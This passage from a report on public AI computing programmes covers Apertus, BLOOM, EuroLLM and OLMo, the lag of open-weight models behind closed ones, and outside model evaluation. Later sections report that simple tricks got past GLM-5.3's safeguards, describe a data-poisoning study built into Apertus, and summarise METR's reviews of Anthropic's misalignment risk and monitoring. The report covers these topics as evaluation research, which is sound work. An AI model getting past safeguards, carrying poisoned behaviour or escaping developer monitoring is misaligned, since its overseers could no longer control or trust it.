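The data rules also weakened the model, though people who work with Apertus disagree about how much. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, a national research programme that adapted the model, said truly open developers have to do without some data, which affects general capability. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy expects only a slight loss of quality. If Binaghi is right, most of the lag comes from experiments and post-training, which need experienced staff and a lot of computing time beyond the final training run.

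Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Switzerland's Apertus project, said in a CSCS announcement (2026) that the project was about giving organisations AI they could trust and inspect, rather than competing with private frontier models. It seems fair to judge the model mainly by that standard, as long as nobody presents it as evidence that Switzerland has caught up with the private labs.

### Who uses Apertus

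Apertus had more than four million downloads by September 2026. Download counts are a weak measure of use, because one person or automated system can download the same model many times. Better evidence comes from the project's community manager, who knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than a hundred models derived from Apertus.

The clearest success is in the canton of Ticino, which is moving its translation of administrative documents to the Apertus model. The migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages and cannot easily send them to a foreign company. In Basel, the news site Bajour uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves.

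Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in a service that answers residents' questions about the city but had not used it for any client by September 2026. The agency cares most about whether the available sources support every part of an answer, and Apertus still lagged behind commercial models on that. Some errors came from the accompanying search software, which once failed to find the latest source on Zurich's population.

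In July 2026 the team released Apertus 1.5, which is better at reasoning than the earlier version and can also process images and sound. Version 2.0 is due in 2027. CSCS now runs the model for Swiss academics, so they no longer need their own chips to use it.

Ticino could have run a stronger Chinese or American open-weight model on its own servers and kept its documents just as private, but it would not have had a record of the training data. For a public office that has to justify its tools under copyright and data protection law, that record may be worth using a weaker model.

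### Other models with public backing

BigScience, a project of more than a thousand volunteer researchers, produced the language model BLOOM in 2022. A French public computing grant worth about €3 million gave the project 384 Nvidia A100 chips on the Jean Zay supercomputer near Paris for three and a half months. BLOOM had 176 billion weights, slightly more than GPT-3, and took slightly more computation to train. But GPT-3 was already two years old, and BLOOM generally did no better on tests in English.

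The volunteers trained BLOOM on about two tokens per weight, which was normal when they planned it. Less than three weeks after the run began, DeepMind published evidence that about 20 tokens per weight would give a much better model for the same computation. The volunteers had a single grant, so they couldn't start again as a company could have.

EuroLLM, led from Lisbon, covers all the official EU languages. Its developers trained it on MareNostrum 5, a EuroHPC machine in Barcelona. OpenEuroLLM, a larger project of 20 universities, companies and computing centres, began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, €20.6 million of it from the EU. Even if the project spent all of it on renting chips at €2 an hour, it would get about 19 million H100e-hours, enough to repeat the Apertus run twice.

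OLMo is a series of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. It is only partly a public project. The institute pays for most of its own computing, but it trained some of the first version on LUMI, a EuroHPC machine in Finland. In August 2025 the institute won support for a successor programme, OMAI, which will build open models for scientists. NSF is contributing $75 million and Nvidia $77 million over five years. If all of that money went to renting chips at $1.95 an hour each, OMAI could run about 1,800 H100e for the full five years, which would supply a little over a twentieth of the computing time for one of today's largest training runs.

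The training compute figures in the table come from the rule of thumb, except for Apertus. The lags for EuroLLM and OLMo are rough estimates based on their benchmark scores.

| Model | Released | Main machine | Training compute (FLOP) | Lag behind the best private models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | Jean Zay, France | 3.9 × 10²³ | About two years |
| EuroLLM-22B | 2025 (preview) | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 5 × 10²³ | Probably more than two years |
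| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | Alps, Switzerland | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | About two years |
| OLMo 3 32B | November 2025 | The institute's own cluster | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | About a year in mathematics, longer in general knowledge |

OLMo 3 came closer to the frontier in mathematics than Apertus did, with about a sixth of the computation. The Allen Institute's permanent team has built several generations of the model, and it trained this one partly on worked reasoning that Chinese open-weight models generated. Both advantages suggest that a public programme with a few thousand chips should keep one experienced team together instead of paying for a new consortium each time.

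### Adapting models that companies release

A public body can get a much stronger model by downloading one. Further training of a 70-billion-weight model on a billion tokens of, say, legal or medical text takes

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁹ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

At 30% utilisation, that is about 390 H100e-hours, which would cost less than $800 to rent. An average NAIRR grant would cover it 18 times over. Preparing the text and checking the results will usually cost far more than renting the chips.

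The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, which people can use but not download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. The gap is wider on some tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in cyber skills, and the lag is about seven months on a test of spatial reasoning about furniture assembly.

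The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result with its own tests. Its July 2026 paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network test weaker evidence because it has fewer exercises of that kind.

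These lags are short enough for most public services. They are minimum figures, because laboratories have stronger models than outsiders can test. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that by mid-July it had an internal model slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

Adapting open-weight models works only while companies keep releasing them, and some have begun to restrict or delay releases. Epoch AI's data show that Meta, which had let anyone download its Llama models, offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own service, and that Alibaba does the same with some of its Qwen models. Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons. A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed a release on those grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*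 (2026).

Pressure to hold back such models will probably grow. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated attacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai, and keeps its own weights closed. But AISI also met little resistance from the safeguards of the earlier open-weight models it tested, and it notes that users can often remove safeguards once they have the weights.

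Nobody can take back a model that a government has already downloaded, so public services would keep running if releases suddenly stopped, but their models would fall further behind. A model that is six months behind today would be a year behind by the middle of 2027. A public body that relies on released models should keep copies of the best ones available and employ a few people who could continue training one if releases stopped.

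### Checking other people's models

Some safety research needs a large public machine. The Swiss team that trained Apertus put artificial passages in the training data so that researchers could study memorisation and data poisoning, in which an attacker adds harmful examples to the text a model learns from. Outsiders can look for signs of poisoning in a finished commercial model, but only a team that trains its own model can control the training data, as this experiment requires. The model may also need to be large, because small models may not behave like large ones.

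Most testing is far cheaper. In AISI's network exercise, one attempt used up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' list prices. Ten attempts with an Opus model cost about $850, as much as renting 18 H100e for a day. Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 for each of six releases.

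Open weights also let several groups check the same model without asking permission. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, AISI's American counterpart, published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 in September 2026 and ranked it the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. Epoch AI agreed with that ranking a month later. AISI's model transparency team also relies on weights for some of its work, because it has to examine a model's internals as well as its answers.

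With closed models, the developer decides what outsiders can examine. The best recent evidence of this comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. One section covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from the company's internal version of the report.

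Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They had much less faith in the safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Those examples suggested that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

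A government with a hundred thousand chips but only the public report would have missed that last point. The three reviewers needed documents, which Anthropic provided on its own terms. The company could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR had been given closer access to the company's systems. On 5 November METR published two studies based on extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

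The other study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), measured how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust. The earlier, shallower review was published without deletions. An evaluator with deeper access may therefore be able to prove less in public, at least while the company controls what the evaluator publishes.

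Access did not settle every question either. METR's and Anthropic's researchers both remained quite unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

So far this access has been voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents inside the companies might start operating outside their developers' control. A company that dislikes the findings could decline the next round. A law could give a public evaluator the same access permanently, let it see every deletion, and have someone other than the company settle disputes about publication. Such a law would probably help more with checking withheld models than another ten thousand chips would.

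### What researchers did with their time

Programmes publish much more about who received computing time than about what recipients produced with it, so outsiders cannot tell how many results required the public machines.

The Apertus figures at least show how much computing time one large project takes from the others. Alps could supply about 94 million GPU-hours a year if every chip ran without interruption. The main run and its overheads used 6% to 9% of that, although they took up more than a third of the machine at the busiest times. The project's community manager acknowledged to Ibrahim that even this share is controversial in Switzerland. A programme that wants both a national model and a broad research community can probably fit in a run of this size every year on a machine like Alps.

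Some of the strongest scientific results have little to do with language models. A team led by the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology used JUPITER and Alps to simulate the whole planet's atmosphere, oceans and land at a resolution of about one kilometre. The work, which few companies would have paid for, won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling, one of the main awards in supercomputing.

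Other claims are harder to assess. When Isambard-AI opened, the British government cited projects on cancer diagnosis and new industrial materials, but that research was still under way. Officials can always find a few impressive projects among several hundred, and the teams behind them might have found computing time elsewhere.

Funders could get better evidence of what public machines add from applications they already hold. Reviewers usually score each proposal, and some teams narrowly win computing time while others narrowly miss it. The two groups should be about equally good, so an evaluator could compare their papers, software and models two or three years later. If the teams that missed out produced nearly as much, the programme is mostly saving researchers money. If they gave up or moved to smaller problems, the public machine made the larger projects possible, and the size of the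 gap in output would help funders decide how many more chips to buy.
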